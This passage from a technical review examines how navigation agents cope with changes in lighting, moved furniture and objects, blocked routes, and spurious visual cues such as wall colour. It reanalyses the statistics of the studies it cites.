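- **The robot.** In VLN-PE, NaVid controls a walking humanoid that can fall or get stuck. Even in bright light it succeeds about half as often as it did on Zhang and Chen's clean images.
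- **The episodes.** VLN-PE leaves out routes with stairs, which makes its set of episodes about a quarter smaller.
- **The rendering.** VLN-PE's images may look unfamiliar to NaVid even in bright light.
- **The strength.** A lamp at 6% intensity doesn't necessarily produce an image at 6% brightness, so one can't match it to a filter setting.

The choice of filter matters too, since NaVid lost far more when Jiang and colleagues added sensor noise to their darkened images.

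Moving shadows probably don't explain NaVid's worse performance in dim light, because VLN-PE dimmed the lights without moving them. VLN-PE's main buildings are also scans. *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026), a study of outdoor drones, describes how a scanned scene can keep the lighting from the day of capture as part of its surfaces. In VLN-PE's buildings, shadows from the scan probably also stay fixed on the walls and floors when the virtual lights change.

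A fairer comparison would keep NaVid in VLN-PE and darken the brightly lit images to the same average brightness as the dimly lit ones. Any remaining difference in success would then come from how the light changed.

### The SPOC lighting sweep

In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied the light intensity in AI2-THOR, a simulator that builds its homes from 3D models instead of scans. They tested SPOC, an agent trained to find objects by imitating shortest paths, on 200 object-search episodes at each intensity from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The best and worst success rates were nearly ten percentage points apart, with no steady trend from dark to bright. They conclude that even moderate changes in lighting can affect the agent.

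Sampling error could produce a gap of this size. SPOC succeeds about half the time, so the standard error of one success rate over 200 episodes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Among 21 independent results with the same true success rate, the highest and lowest differ on average by about 3.8 standard errors, or 13 points, which is more than the gap in the sweep.

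The results aren't fully independent, though, because every setting used the same 200 episodes. Easy episodes tend to succeed at every intensity and hard ones tend to fail, which makes the rates more alike. Another of the paper's tests gives a way to allow for this. When the researchers chose the intensity at random, SPOC failed in 23% of the episodes that it had solved in normal light. Suppose 23% of all episodes change outcome between any two settings, with equal numbers going each way. The relevant standard error is then

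$$\sqrt{\frac{0.23}{2 \times 200}} \approx 2.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the expected gap across 21 settings is about 9 points, close to the observed one. Lighting may therefore change which episodes succeed without making any intensity harder overall.

Some of the gap could still be due to light intensity. The paper's percentages imply that SPOC solved between 99 and 106 of the 200 episodes in different runs under normal light, a spread of only 3.5 points. Testing each intensity several times would help separate its effect from this variation between runs.

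The sweep also provides little evidence about performance in darkness, because another light source must have kept the rooms visible at intensity 0. Success at that setting was within ten points of the best result, which would be very surprising if the agent's images had been black.

### Worst-case lighting

Li and colleagues also searched for the most harmful lighting in each episode. Under the worst constant light found, SPOC failed in about six in ten of the episodes it normally solved. When the search could also switch the light on and off any number of times, SPOC failed in nearly all of them. In both cases, FLaRe, a version of SPOC trained further with reinforcement learning, failed in about half of the episodes it normally solved.

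The result for constant light is partly a matter of repeated attempts. The search tries one intensity after another and stops as soon as the agent fails. If each attempt had an independent 23% chance of failure, four attempts would produce at least one failure in

$$1 - 0.77^4 \approx 65\%$$

of episodes, slightly more than the search achieved. Real episodes differ in difficulty, so this calculation is only rough. A useful control would give SPOC the same number of attempts in unchanged light and count how many episodes failed at least once.

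The switching result has less of this problem, but its worst case involves more switching than most homes would have. With one to three switches per episode, SPOC's failure rate was at most five percentage points higher than under constant light. It approached 100% only with unlimited switching, and switching equally often at random moments was nearly as harmful. Frequent flicker evidently affects this agent much more than someone turning a lamp on or off as the robot passes.

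### Image encoders in dim light

Some image encoders might tolerate dim light better than others. *LCLA*, by Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026), allows a comparison because its agents share the same design apart from the encoder. The researchers first trained an expert controller on the exact directions and distances of the goal and obstacles, without images, so it never learned from light or colour. They then froze the controller and trained a small network to convert an image encoder's output into the controller's internal representation, a list of 256 numbers.

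They tried three encoders that had learned from pictures paired with text: CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Each agent approached objects in a simulated room that it had not trained in, with 30 episodes for each of 12 goals. The target was visible from the start, so the agent didn't have to search. Success rates in percent were:

| Encoder | Very low light | Low | Default | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
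| CLIP | 53.8 | 63.9 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | 64.6 | 71.3 | 77.1 | 71.9 | 75.0 |
| SigLIP2 | 70.9 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 81.4 |

Subedi and colleagues conclude that the stronger encoders are substantially more robust, but their results don't clearly show that SigLIP2 loses less success in the dark than CLIP or SigLIP. SigLIP2 gives the best result at every light level, and its lead over CLIP is similar in default light (18 points) and very low light (17 points). In very low light, CLIP keeps 86% of its default success, SigLIP 84% and SigLIP2 88%, and 360 episodes per condition are too few to distinguish these figures reliably. SigLIP2 is still a good choice for a robot that has to work in dim rooms, because it makes a better agent in general.

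All three agents also trained on images with random changes to colour, contrast and sharpness. This may have helped each of them in dim light, and the differences between encoders might be larger without it.

### Event cameras

An ordinary camera records whole images at regular intervals, while each pixel in an event camera records changes in brightness as they happen. This lets event cameras work across a very wide range of light levels. In *eNavi*, Ramesh, Chanda and colleagues (2026) tested whether an event camera helps a robot follow a person through a dim room.

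They mounted an event camera and a colour camera behind a beam splitter, so that both had the same view, and recorded about two hours of a human driving the robot by remote control. They then trained three policies to predict the driver's speed and turning rate: one from colour images, one from events and one from both. The table gives the average prediction error for policies that trained on three different paths in normal light, where lower is better:

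| Input | Normal light | Low light | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.0463 | 0.0514 | 0.0051 |
| Events | 0.0305 | 0.0534 | 0.0229 |
| Both | 0.0335 | 0.0467 | 0.0132 |

The policy with both cameras has the lowest error in low light, but the colour-only policy's error rises least from normal light. Ramesh and colleagues state that combining the cameras gives the smaller change, which contradicts their figures. The colour-only policy's error may have risen even less than reported. Each total error should be the average of a speed error and a turning error, but this policy's two errors in normal light average 0.0513, while the printed total is 0.0463. If the printed total is a mistake, low light hardly changed the policy's error.

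The final error matters more than the rise in error when choosing a policy to use in the dark, and by that measure using both cameras is better. The rise better shows whether low light caused the errors, and it does not support the paper's claim that colour-only policies fail in low light. On a single, simpler path, the colour-only policy had the lowest error in both lighting conditions.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the camera with the effect of training, because Ramesh and colleagues kept the colour encoder frozen but trained the event encoder on the task. This difference may explain much of the colour policy's higher error in normal light. They scored predictions on recorded drives, where a mistake doesn't change the next image, so a small steering error could matter more on a moving robot. They warn that combining the colour and event streams in real time would strain the robot's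 onboard computer.

### Dim rooms and real cameras

In eNavi, a fixed signal set the colour camera's exposure time, so the camera could not use a longer exposure in low light, although many robots' cameras can. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) measured how much difference this ability may make. It used a robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket, and did not test navigation.

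Cowling ran four policies at about 520 lux and again at about 45 lux, an 11.5-fold drop in room light. Average image brightness fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. The arm succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. With so few attempts, the data are compatible with anything from a 23-point loss to a 19-point gain in success rate.

Both of Cowling's cameras were set to automatic exposure, which most likely made up for the missing light, so the experiment doesn't show that the policies can cope with dark images. Cowling did not repeat the test with the exposure locked. A simulator that dims the lamps without adjusting the exposure may therefore overstate the harm from an evenly dim room. VLN-PE's dim setting cuts lamp intensity 17-fold, and a camera like Cowling's might have corrected for much of that before the images reached NaVid.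 VLN-PE and LCLA both use Isaac Sim, whose renderer can imitate automatic exposure, so researchers could run the same agent with that feature on and off.

Simulation can also leave out image degradation from real cameras, such as motion blur and noise in low light. Cowling found no sign of extra motion blur, but blur might be worse for a robot turning quickly in a darker room. Cowling couldn't tell whether low light had made the policies' images noisier, because video compression had removed most of the grain from the recordings.

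Changes in lighting can make real navigation robots fail. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) drove a wheeled robot along indoor routes to collect a series of pictures, then had it repeat the routes by steering towards each picture in turn. When the lighting changed between the two drives, three earlier methods failed in all 12 of their runs. One of them, ViNT, had succeeded in 11 of 12 runs through open spaces without such a change. Their own agent, FAINT, succeeded in all 12 runs with changed lighting.

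These robots have to match their camera view with an image taken in different light. Exposure control can bring the two images to a similar brightness, but it can't correct for shadows that have moved. FAINT uses a frozen image encoder that combines what several large vision models have learned, which may help it match places despite such differences. FAINT was also trained in simulation, whereas the other three were trained on real recordings, so the result doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from the encoder.

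## Moved furniture, relocated objects and blocked routes

Moving furniture or other objects changes a home's layout as well as its appearance, unlike switching off a lamp. The difficulty this creates for an agent depends on what the agent already knows. In a home it has never visited, an unusual layout can mislead it, because it learned from its training homes which objects tend to be near each other. In a home it has already explored, its memory goes out of date when someone moves things. If an obstacle blocks its route, it has to replan. A sofa pushed across a doorway can both make the agent's map wrong and block its way.

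### Expectations about unfamiliar homes

An agent that saw many laptops on desks during training will tend to look for them near desks. This saves time in most homes but slows the search if the laptop is kept on the sofa. In *Layout-based Causal Inference for Object Navigation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) counted which objects appeared together in the training rooms and in each test room. An ObjectNav agent tended to find a target object more often when the object's counts in the test room were closer to those in training. This doesn't prove that the layout caused the failures, since objects in unusual surroundings may also be harder to see.

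Their remedy estimates how strongly the learned expectation influences each action, then subtracts part of that influence:

1. Before training, an agent wanders through the training rooms and counts, for each object category $i$, how often every other category $j$ appears in the same view. These counts, $\alpha_{ij}$, are its starting expectations.
2. In a new home, an object detector labels each image, and the agent adds the new counts $n_j$ to the old ones. The expected probability of seeing category $j$ near category $i$ becomes

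$$w_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij} + n_j}{\sum_k (\alpha_{ik} + n_k)}$$

3. The agent measures how far the latest image has shifted these expectations, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It averages the result over all categories and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. This is the layout gap, $D$.
4. The policy runs twice. The normal run gives a score for each action, $a$. In the other run, zeros replace the current observation and the goal, but the network keeps the internal features that it had computed from the real ones. The resulting scores, $\bar{a}$, reflect only the learned association between scene and goal.
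5. The agent chooses its action from the corrected scores

$$a - \max(0,\, D - 0.5)\,\bar{a}$$

For example, suppose the counts for laptops are 6 with desks, 3 with beds and 1 with sofas. The expected probability of a sofa is 0.1. If the agent then sees a laptop in front of two sofas, the probability rises to 3/12, or 0.25.

Since $D$ stays below 1, the agent never subtracts more than half of $\bar{a}$. It does most of the subtracting early in an episode, because $D$ shrinks as the counts build up. $D$ depends on how much the latest image changes the agent's expectations, not on how unusual the home is. By the time $D$ is small, those expectations have moved closer to the actual home.

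In AI2-THOR, the updated expectations raised one agent's success rate from 66.5% to 71.4%, and the partial subtraction raised it further to 75.0%. Subtracting all of $\bar{a}$ at every step gave 69.2%, lower than the 71.4% without subtraction. The learned expectations therefore help this agent more than they mislead it, even in unfamiliar rooms. Across four agents, the complete method added 4 to 8 points in AI2-THOR and 9 to 10 in RoboTHOR. It added only 1.6 points to the modular system of Chaplot and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues attribute this small gain to how little of that system is learned, though the test also used different homes.

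### What language models expect of a room

L3MVN, one of the agents in NavTrust, gets its expectations from a language model rather than from training homes. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (Miura, 2026) examined what two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, have learned about rooms. Miura wrote each real room as a list of objects with sizes and coordinates, changed one property of the layout, and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the real list or the altered one. The changes were piling everything up near the centre of the room, pulling objects away from the walls, swapping their positions and swapping their sizes. The tests used no images or robot.

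For fixtures in real kitchens, such as sinks and stoves, both models gave the real layout the higher probability in at least 89% of rooms under every change. But for movable furniture, Qwen gave the pile the higher probability in 97% of offices and 91% of living rooms, and Gemma did so in more than 70% of each.

Much of this may have little to do with furniture. Sorting a kitchen's list alphabetically, without moving anything, raised the probability Qwen gave it in about 80% of kitchens. Piling objects up makes their coordinates more alike, and Miura found signs that the models give higher probability to text with repetitive numbers. The probability a model gives a written layout is therefore a poor measure of whether it knows how people arrange their furniture.

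Miura also had the models generate rooms, and used the positions of the objects in them to guide a simulated search. The search divided a real room into squares and opened the most promising ones first. On average, it had to open 42% to 49% of the room with the models' layouts, 50% in random order, and 21% to 35% with layouts of other real rooms. Smoothing the predicted positions improved the models' results, but the real layouts still worked much better.

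The models were much better at predicting which objects a type of room contains, with rank correlations of 0.75 (Qwen) and 0.67 (Gemma) with real rooms. These results support L3MVN's approach of using a language model for such associations and a map for geometry, but they would not support asking a language model for a sofa's coordinates in an unseen living room.

The models may be more useful when an object is already in view. When Miura's prompt moved a desk to another wall, the chair each model generated moved with it, by 69% of the desk's displacement for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. Nobody has yet measured whether this would shorten a search.

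### Training for one particular home

A robot that will work in a single home can learn what to expect there. *Phone2Proc* (Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues, 2022) starts with a ten-minute phone scan, which records the walls, doors, windows and large furniture. A program then generates 1,000 simulated versions of the home that keep the scanned layout but vary the furniture models, small objects, materials, lighting and clutter, a form of domain randomisation. An agent already trained on other simulated homes gets further training on these versions.

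On a real robot with only a colour camera, such agents found their targets in 70.7% of 75 episodes across five spaces. An agent with the same design but further training on general simulated homes succeeded in 34.7%.

To find out whether the variation mattered, Deitke and colleagues trained another agent in an exact replica of one apartment. The replica took five days to build. While the real apartment matched it, this agent and the Phone2Proc agent each succeeded in 11 of 15 episodes. The replica-trained agent failed when the researchers moved the target object 1.5 m, scattered clutter, adjusted the chairs, pushed the dining furniture closer to a wall or had people walk around. With the dining furniture moved, it stopped at a lamp while looking for the television. The lamp had stood next to the television in the replica, so the agent had probably memorised the pair. The Phone2Proc agent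 coped with all five changes.

Nearly all of these tests were single episodes. An agent that succeeds 73% of the time would pass five independent tests about 21% of the time, so the Phone2Proc agent's successes are only weak evidence that the changes didn't affect it. The replica-trained agent's failures are much harder to attribute to chance, since an agent with the same 73% success rate would fail all five tests only about 0.1% of the time. All 1,000 training versions keep the large furniture where it was in the scan, so it is unclear how the Phone2Proc agent would handle a bed that had moved to another room.

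The replica-trained agent must have stored the apartment's layout somewhere in its network, but not necessarily in the part that processes images. Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, used six versions of one apartment from Replica, a set of detailed 3D scans. The versions contain the same objects in very different arrangements. The researchers trained some colour-camera PointNav agents on three versions and others on the remaining three, then compared how the agents' image encoders responded to the same pictures. Their measure of distance was

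$$D_{\text{PWCCA}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k \rho_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between the two encoders' responses along direction $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is larger for directions that account for more of the response. Encoders from different arrangements were no further apart than encoders from the same arrangements whose training had started from different random weights. An encoder from one set of arrangements also worked in the other set when the researchers froze it and trained the rest of the agent there.

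This doesn't show that an agent would behave equally well in a rearranged home, because the part of the network that chooses actions had fresh training in the new arrangements. Without that training, the encoder could represent a sofa as before while the rest of the network still chose to turn left at it, as the old layout required. PointNav also gives the agent the direction of its goal, so memorising object positions is less useful to it than to an ObjectNav agent. As Wijmans and colleagues point out, the measure also does not capture how useful a representation is for the task.

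### When memory goes out of date

A memorised layout can remain useful after furniture moves if the goals stay in the same places. In *Long Range Neural Navigation Policies for the Real World*, Wahid, Toshev and colleagues (2019) trained a policy on panoramas from three passes through one 200 m by 100 m office building, then tested it on images from another pass. Two thirds of the training images were four months older than the test images, and people had moved or replaced some of the furniture in between. The policy still came within 3 m of its goal in 96% of 200 runs, each starting at least 30 m away. On a real robot, with training images three to seven months old, it succeeded in 80% of 40 runs.

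Wahid and colleagues report that most of the failures on the recorded images came from changes in the building. They did not run a comparison test in an unchanged building, but with only about eight failures in 200 runs, the changes can't have lowered the success rate much. The goals were fixed places, and the walls and corridors leading to them had not moved.

Finding a mug or a newspaper is harder because the target itself may have moved. To test this, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built LiSoNav-Eval, described in *Lifelong Small-Object Navigation in Changing Object Layouts*, with 1,199 searches for small household objects in 28 scanned homes. The searches are grouped into 145 sequences. An agent starts each sequence with no knowledge of the home and carries out three or four rounds of two or three searches. Objects move only between rounds, when the program relocates some of them while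 the agent isn't looking. As a result, 45% of all searches are for an object that has moved.

The agent receives a description such as "Find the tissue box on the speckled countertop near the sink". It succeeds if it stops within 1.5 m of the object and fails once its path is more than ten times as long as the shortest route. The table gives success rates in percent. The figures for unmoved targets are calculated from the other two columns.

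| Agent | Memory between searches | All targets | Unmoved targets | Moved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | None | 12.3 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| AstraNav | Fixed | 12.2 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| 3D-Mem | Fixed | 21.9 | 25.8 | 17.2 |
| DualMap | Revisable | 13.9 | 16.9 | 10.3 |
| DynaMem | Revisable | 18.0 | 20.6 | 14.9 |
| IVAM-Nav | Revisable | 33.4 | 35.8 | 30.5 |

Here "fixed" means the agent adds to its memory but has no specific way to correct old entries. DualMap also needed a tour of each home before the test.

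VLFM, which keeps no memory between searches, does about 1 point worse on moved targets than on unmoved ones, while the agents with memory do 5 to 9 points worse. Even so, 3D-Mem, one of the agents with memory, finds more of the moved targets than VLFM does, even though it can't correct its memory.

3D-Mem beats both DualMap and DynaMem, so the ability to revise memory doesn't determine the ranking. These agents also differ in how well they detect small objects. When Huang and colleagues gave 3D-Mem perfect detection of small objects within 1 m, its overall success rose from 21.9% to 27.5%.

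They also ran three agents on 245 searches with and without relocation. They report that AstraNav lost 25% of its success rate, DynaMem 16% and their own agent, IVAM-Nav, 10%, and conclude that IVAM-Nav is the least affected. But the three agents lost similar numbers of successful searches, about nine, eight and ten respectively. IVAM-Nav's percentage is smaller because it succeeded more often without relocation, so the comparison doesn't show that its memory withstands relocation better.

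Stronger evidence comes from altering IVAM-Nav itself. This agent looks at tables and counters from several viewpoints and stores each image with the camera's position. Later it returns to the same viewpoint and compares the new image with the old one. If they differ, it inspects the surface again and updates its memory. Huang and colleagues removed parts of this system and repeated the 245 searches, with a picture of the target as an extra aid:

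| Version of IVAM-Nav | Success rate (%) | SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36.7 | 21.4 |
| No memory between searches | 33.1 | 9.2 |
| Memory without updates | 24.9 | 14.2 |

The agent's success rate was 8 points lower with memory it never corrected than with no memory. This difference is about two standard errors, assuming the two sets of searches are independent, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. A likely cause is that the agent keeps going back to places where the object used to be and uses up its allowed distance.

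The version without memory finds more objects, but the version with uncorrected memory has the higher SPL. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average route efficiency of 0.28 without memory and 0.57 with uncorrected memory, so successful routes are roughly twice as long without memory. The better choice for a robot that can't update its memory therefore depends on whether its owner cares more about finding the object or about speed. It must also depend on how often objects move, since uncorrected memory could well give the higher success rate too in a home where they rarely do.

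Old memories seem to account for much of the loss on moved objects, though some of it may come from those objects being in harder places. IVAM-Nav's success was 12 points lower for moved targets than for unmoved ones when it had seen the target before, and 3 points lower when it had not.

The effect of distance is less clear. IVAM-Nav found 35.5% of the targets that had moved less than 7.5 m and 25.5% of those that had moved further. But VLFM's success rate also fell, from 13.9% to 9.7%, even though it had no old memory to rely on. So some of the targets that moved further must be harder to find for other reasons, perhaps because long moves are only possible in large homes.

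### When the instructed route is closed

Even a VLN agent with no memory of the home can have trouble with blocked routes, because its instruction may describe a route that is no longer open. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Navigating Beyond Instructions* by altering Room-to-Room, where agents jump between panoramas. They removed one, two or three connections along the described route, always leaving another way to the goal. They then used an image-generation model to paint an obstacle, such as a suitcase, chair or dog, into the panoramas at both ends of each removed connection. They did not change the instruction.

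Most of the five agents they tested succeeded on 60% to 70% of the original routes, but on only around 40% with a single connection closed. The next table gives the success rates in unfamiliar buildings of two agents, HAMT and DUET, under three kinds of training:

| Agent | Training | Clear route | 1 closed | 2 closed | 3 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT | Clear routes | 65 | 34 | 22 | 16 |
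| HAMT | Clear and blocked routes | 64 | 49 | 42 | 35 |
| HAMT | ObVLN | 67 | 51 | 43 | 38 |
| DUET | Clear routes | 72 | 44 | 31 | 23 |
| DUET | Clear and blocked routes | 65 | 65 | 63 | 60 |
| DUET | ObVLN | 72 | 67 | 65 | 63 |

A detour makes the route longer, which gives an agent more chances to go wrong, but this explains only part of the drop. One closure increases the average route from 6 viewpoints to about 8. If every move between viewpoints had the same independent risk of failure, DUET's success rate would have fallen from 72% to about 63%, but it fell to 44%.

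Agents trained only on clear routes keep moving after they reach an obstacle. With one connection closed, HAMT's average path grows from 15 m to 23 m, and it stops an average of 6.8 m from the goal instead of 3.7 m. With three closed, it travels 31 m and stops 10 m away. It doesn't find its way back to the part of the route that the rest of the instruction describes.

Training on blocked routes helps a great deal but can teach an agent to make unnecessary detours. After DUET was trained on a mix of clear and blocked routes, its average path on clear routes grew from 17 m to 25 m, and its success rate on them fell by 7 points. ObVLN, the training method Hong and colleagues propose, avoids most of this by starting with clear routes and gradually raising the share of blocked ones to half.

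For agents that keep a map, ObVLN also marks the place behind the obstacle. DUET's map is a graph of the viewpoints it has seen. When DUET reaches a closed connection, it adds a placeholder 3 m away in the direction of the obstacle. If it later gets close to that spot by another route and sees the obstruction from there, it links the placeholder to its current position and can resume the instructed route. With three connections closed, the placeholders raised success from 56% to 63%. HAMT can't use placeholders because it has no such map, which may be one reason it gains less from ObVLN.

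When a simulator blocks a route by removing a connection from its graph, the agent never has to judge whether it could squeeze past an obstacle. Wahid and colleagues tested this with an office robot in four runs, placing two bins and a chair in a hallway and leaving a gap about 50% wider than the robot's base. The policy that chose the route still gave the correct commands. A separate controller with a laser distance sensor steered the robot through the gap, so this kind of blockage needs good local steering but no new route.

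A messy house may have no clear route. *CaMP* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies interactive navigation, in which the agent can also act on the objects in its way. Such an agent has more actions to choose from and must learn what each one does to the objects.

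## Which visual cues navigation agents depend on

When the agent trained in a replica of one apartment stopped at a lamp while looking for the television, its mistake suggested which cue it had learned. A drop in success under blur or dirt is much less informative. The blur may have removed something the agent needed and ought to use, such as the edge of a doorway, or added something misleading, such as a smear that looks like an obstacle. Neither would show that the agent relied on a spurious cue.

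### What a loss under corruption can show

Retraining helps to separate missing information from misleading images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But classifiers of the same design reached 63.5% when they trained from scratch on the altered photographs. Most of the necessary information was evidently still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had never encountered such images. The share of the loss that remained after retraining was only

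$$\frac{76.7 - 63.5}{76.7 - 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

RobustNav allows a similar calculation because Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave their colour-only PointNav agent about 166,000 more steps of training, with rewards, under each of four visual corruptions. Success under spatter rose from 33.6% to 91.8%, leaving 11% of the original drop in success. With the narrower field of view, it rose from 42.5% to 72.9%, leaving 46% of the drop. Missing information therefore probably explains little of the harm from spatter but could explain much more of the harm from a narrow view. Some of each gain may also come from the agent becoming familiar with the apartments.

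A retrained network may learn to use cues that the original ignored, though, so retraining shows what the altered images still contain rather than what the original agent relied on.

Another safeguard is to compare the drop in success with the drop caused by an equally large change elsewhere. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) hid every word for an object in the instructions given to VLN agents and, as a control, hid the same number of random words. For PREVALENT, an indoor agent, hiding the object words cut success by 20% and hiding random words cut it by 8%, so the object words mattered. For RCONCAT, which follows directions through city streets, the drops were 34% and 44%, so the 34% drop is not good evidence that it used the objects in its instructions. RCONCAT depended far more on words for directions. Hiding those cut its success by 73%, against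 22% in the matching control.

Even a loss that passes both checks shows only that the agent uses a cue. To show that the cue is spurious, researchers have to change it alone and leave the useful information intact. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, set out this test for robot arms that follow instructions. Let $T$ be the task in the instruction and $Z$ an irrelevant visual cue. In training, task A always comes with cue A and task B with cue B:

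$$(T_A, Z_A), \quad (T_B, Z_B)$$

The test crosses the pairs:

$$(T_A, Z_B), \quad (T_B, Z_A)$$

The robot can still see everything it needs for the task, so a policy that learned the intended skill should still succeed. Gerigk and colleagues also record a shortcut rate, the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. If the robot fails without attempting the task that matches the cue, the success rate falls but the shortcut rate does not rise.

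The spurious cue was the camera's viewpoint, which differed between the two tasks. Models trained on the same demonstrations responded very differently to it. SmolVLA, a small model, showed no shortcut behaviour, but a version of it built on a different vision-language model was highly susceptible. An agent therefore won't necessarily learn a spurious cue in its training data.

### Houses with colour-coded rooms

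Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, ran this kind of test on ObjectNav. They planted a spurious cue in the training houses, then moved it. The houses came from ProcTHOR-10k, a collection of 10,000 computer-generated homes whose surfaces and objects researchers can change at will. The experiment worked like this:

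1. They chose houses with one kitchen, one living room and one bedroom. Each room type had three target objects, such as the fridge, kettle and apple in the kitchen, and each house contained exactly one of each target.
2. They made every object of a given type look the same in all the houses, and did the same for the floors and ceilings of each room type. They also removed windows and wall decorations.
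3. In 20 training houses, all kitchens had red walls, all living rooms blue walls and all bedrooms green walls.
4. They tested the agent in five new layouts, with the walls of zero, one, two or three rooms repainted. The room containing the target was always the first to change. Each of these four test sets had 1,080 episodes, spread evenly over the layouts, colour combinations and targets.

The training and test houses used the same three colours, and all four test sets used the same layouts. Apart from chance, any difference in success between the sets therefore had to come from which colour each room had.

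The agent was EmbCLIP, which passes colour images through a frozen CLIP encoder to a recurrent network that chooses the actions. It has two versions. The closed-world version combines the image features with the target category before they reach the recurrent network, while the open-world version feeds CLIP's summary of the image straight in. This table shows what happened when only the target's room changed colour:

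| Agent | Success, original colours (%) | Success, target room repainted (%) | SPL, original | SPL, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | 68 | 30 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Open-world | 45 | 14 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Open-world with language-based augmentation | 39 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Repainting one room cut the open-world agent's success by 69%. The agent may have been looking for a colour, or it may have had trouble recognising a fridge in front of a green wall because it had never seen one there.

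Hoftijzer and colleagues compared two ways of repainting the other rooms, using the closed-world agent. Suppose the agent is looking for a bed and has learned to associate beds with green walls, but the bedroom is now blue. If the living room becomes green, the change is deceptive because green walls now mark the wrong room. If the living room becomes red, the change is non-deceptive because no room is green. In both cases, two rooms have unfamiliar walls.

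Compared with non-deceptive changes, deceptive changes lowered success and SPL further, left the agent further from its target, and made episodes shorter. In one example, an agent looking for something in the bedroom walked into a green living room and stopped when it saw the sofa, without searching the bedroom. After a non-deceptive change, it explored much of the house before failing. A learned rule of going to the green room can explain this difference, which is hard to explain by unfamiliar combinations of walls and furniture.

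A navigation agent can fail by getting lost or by walking competently to the wrong room. RobustNav's PointNav agent typically failed under blur by running out of steps far from the goal. The colour-following agent can avoid furniture, find a room and decide to stop, but it stops in the wrong room. Both failures score zero for the episode. Better obstacle avoidance might help the lost agent, but it would only get the colour-following agent to the wrong room sooner. A monitor that checked for collisions or unusually long episodes would probably miss the colour-following agent's failure too.

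Hoftijzer and colleagues based their conclusion on success rates, episode lengths and example routes. They did not report how often the agent stopped in the room with the learned colour, which would be equivalent to a shortcut rate. The agent clearly used wall colour, but it is unclear what share of its failures came from following it.

The experiment also made the cue unusually easy to learn. Colour predicted the room type perfectly, and the 20 training houses varied in little else. Such links would be weaker in an ordinary training set but could be harder to notice. Hoftijzer and colleagues give the example of small objects that ProcTHOR always places on certain larger ones. An agent trained there might never look for a pen on the floor.

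Whether a cue is spurious also depends on where the robot will work. If a hotel chain painted all its bathrooms blue, its cleaning robots could reliably find them by looking for blue walls, but the same rule would fail in a private home.

### Changing image features with words

The obvious remedy is to train with walls of many colours, but some simulators make this difficult, especially those that use scans of real buildings. The language-based augmentation in the last row of the table changes the image features instead. CLIP represents pictures and phrases as lists of numbers (vectors) in a common space, where a picture lies close to a description of it. The difference between the vectors for "a photo of a blue wall" and "a photo of a green wall" should therefore point roughly from green walls to blue ones. The method adds such a difference to the vector for the current image, $I_t$:

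$$I'_t = I_t + \alpha\,(T_i - T_j)$$

Here $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the text vectors for two different wall colours, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Hoftijzer and colleagues used $\alpha = 50$. Three colours give $3 \times 2 = 6$ possible differences, and the program picks one at random at each step.

If the agent is in a green bedroom and the program adds "blue minus green" to the view's vector, the result should resemble the vector of a blue bedroom. Over many steps, the agent sees the same room in several colours, so colour becomes unreliable and the agent has to use other cues, such as furniture.

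However, the formula doesn't use the wall's actual colour. Only two of the six differences subtract green, so most changes to a green bedroom don't correspond to repainting it. For example, adding "red minus blue" to a green room has no obvious meaning. The method may work mainly by making all colour information unreliable. Adding random changes of the same size would test whether the words matter, but Hoftijzer and colleagues compared the method only with the unaugmented agent.

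Repainting the target's room cut the success rate by 69% (31 percentage points) without augmentation and by 23% (9 points) with it. The method needed one extra layer and increased training time from 88 to 90 GPU-hours.

Augmentation also lowered the agent's success rate by 6 points in houses with the original colours. Its 30% success rate in repainted houses only matched that of the closed-world agent without augmentation. The augmented agent is much less sensitive to wall colour, but it isn't the best agent in either condition.

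The larger limitation is that someone has to know about the spurious cue and describe it in words. Hoftijzer and colleagues knew about theirs because they had planted it, and they tuned $\alpha$ for this dataset and this cue. They acknowledge that ordinary colour randomisation might handle such a simple case, and suggest using language for biases that are harder to randomise, such as pillows that always lie on beds.

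### Why VLN agents do worse in new buildings

Agents trained on Room-to-Room usually do better in the buildings they trained in than in new ones, even though nobody deliberately planted a cue in the dataset. Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, list gaps of 10 to 31 percentage points for nine of ten earlier agents. They looked for the cause by ruling out possible explanations.

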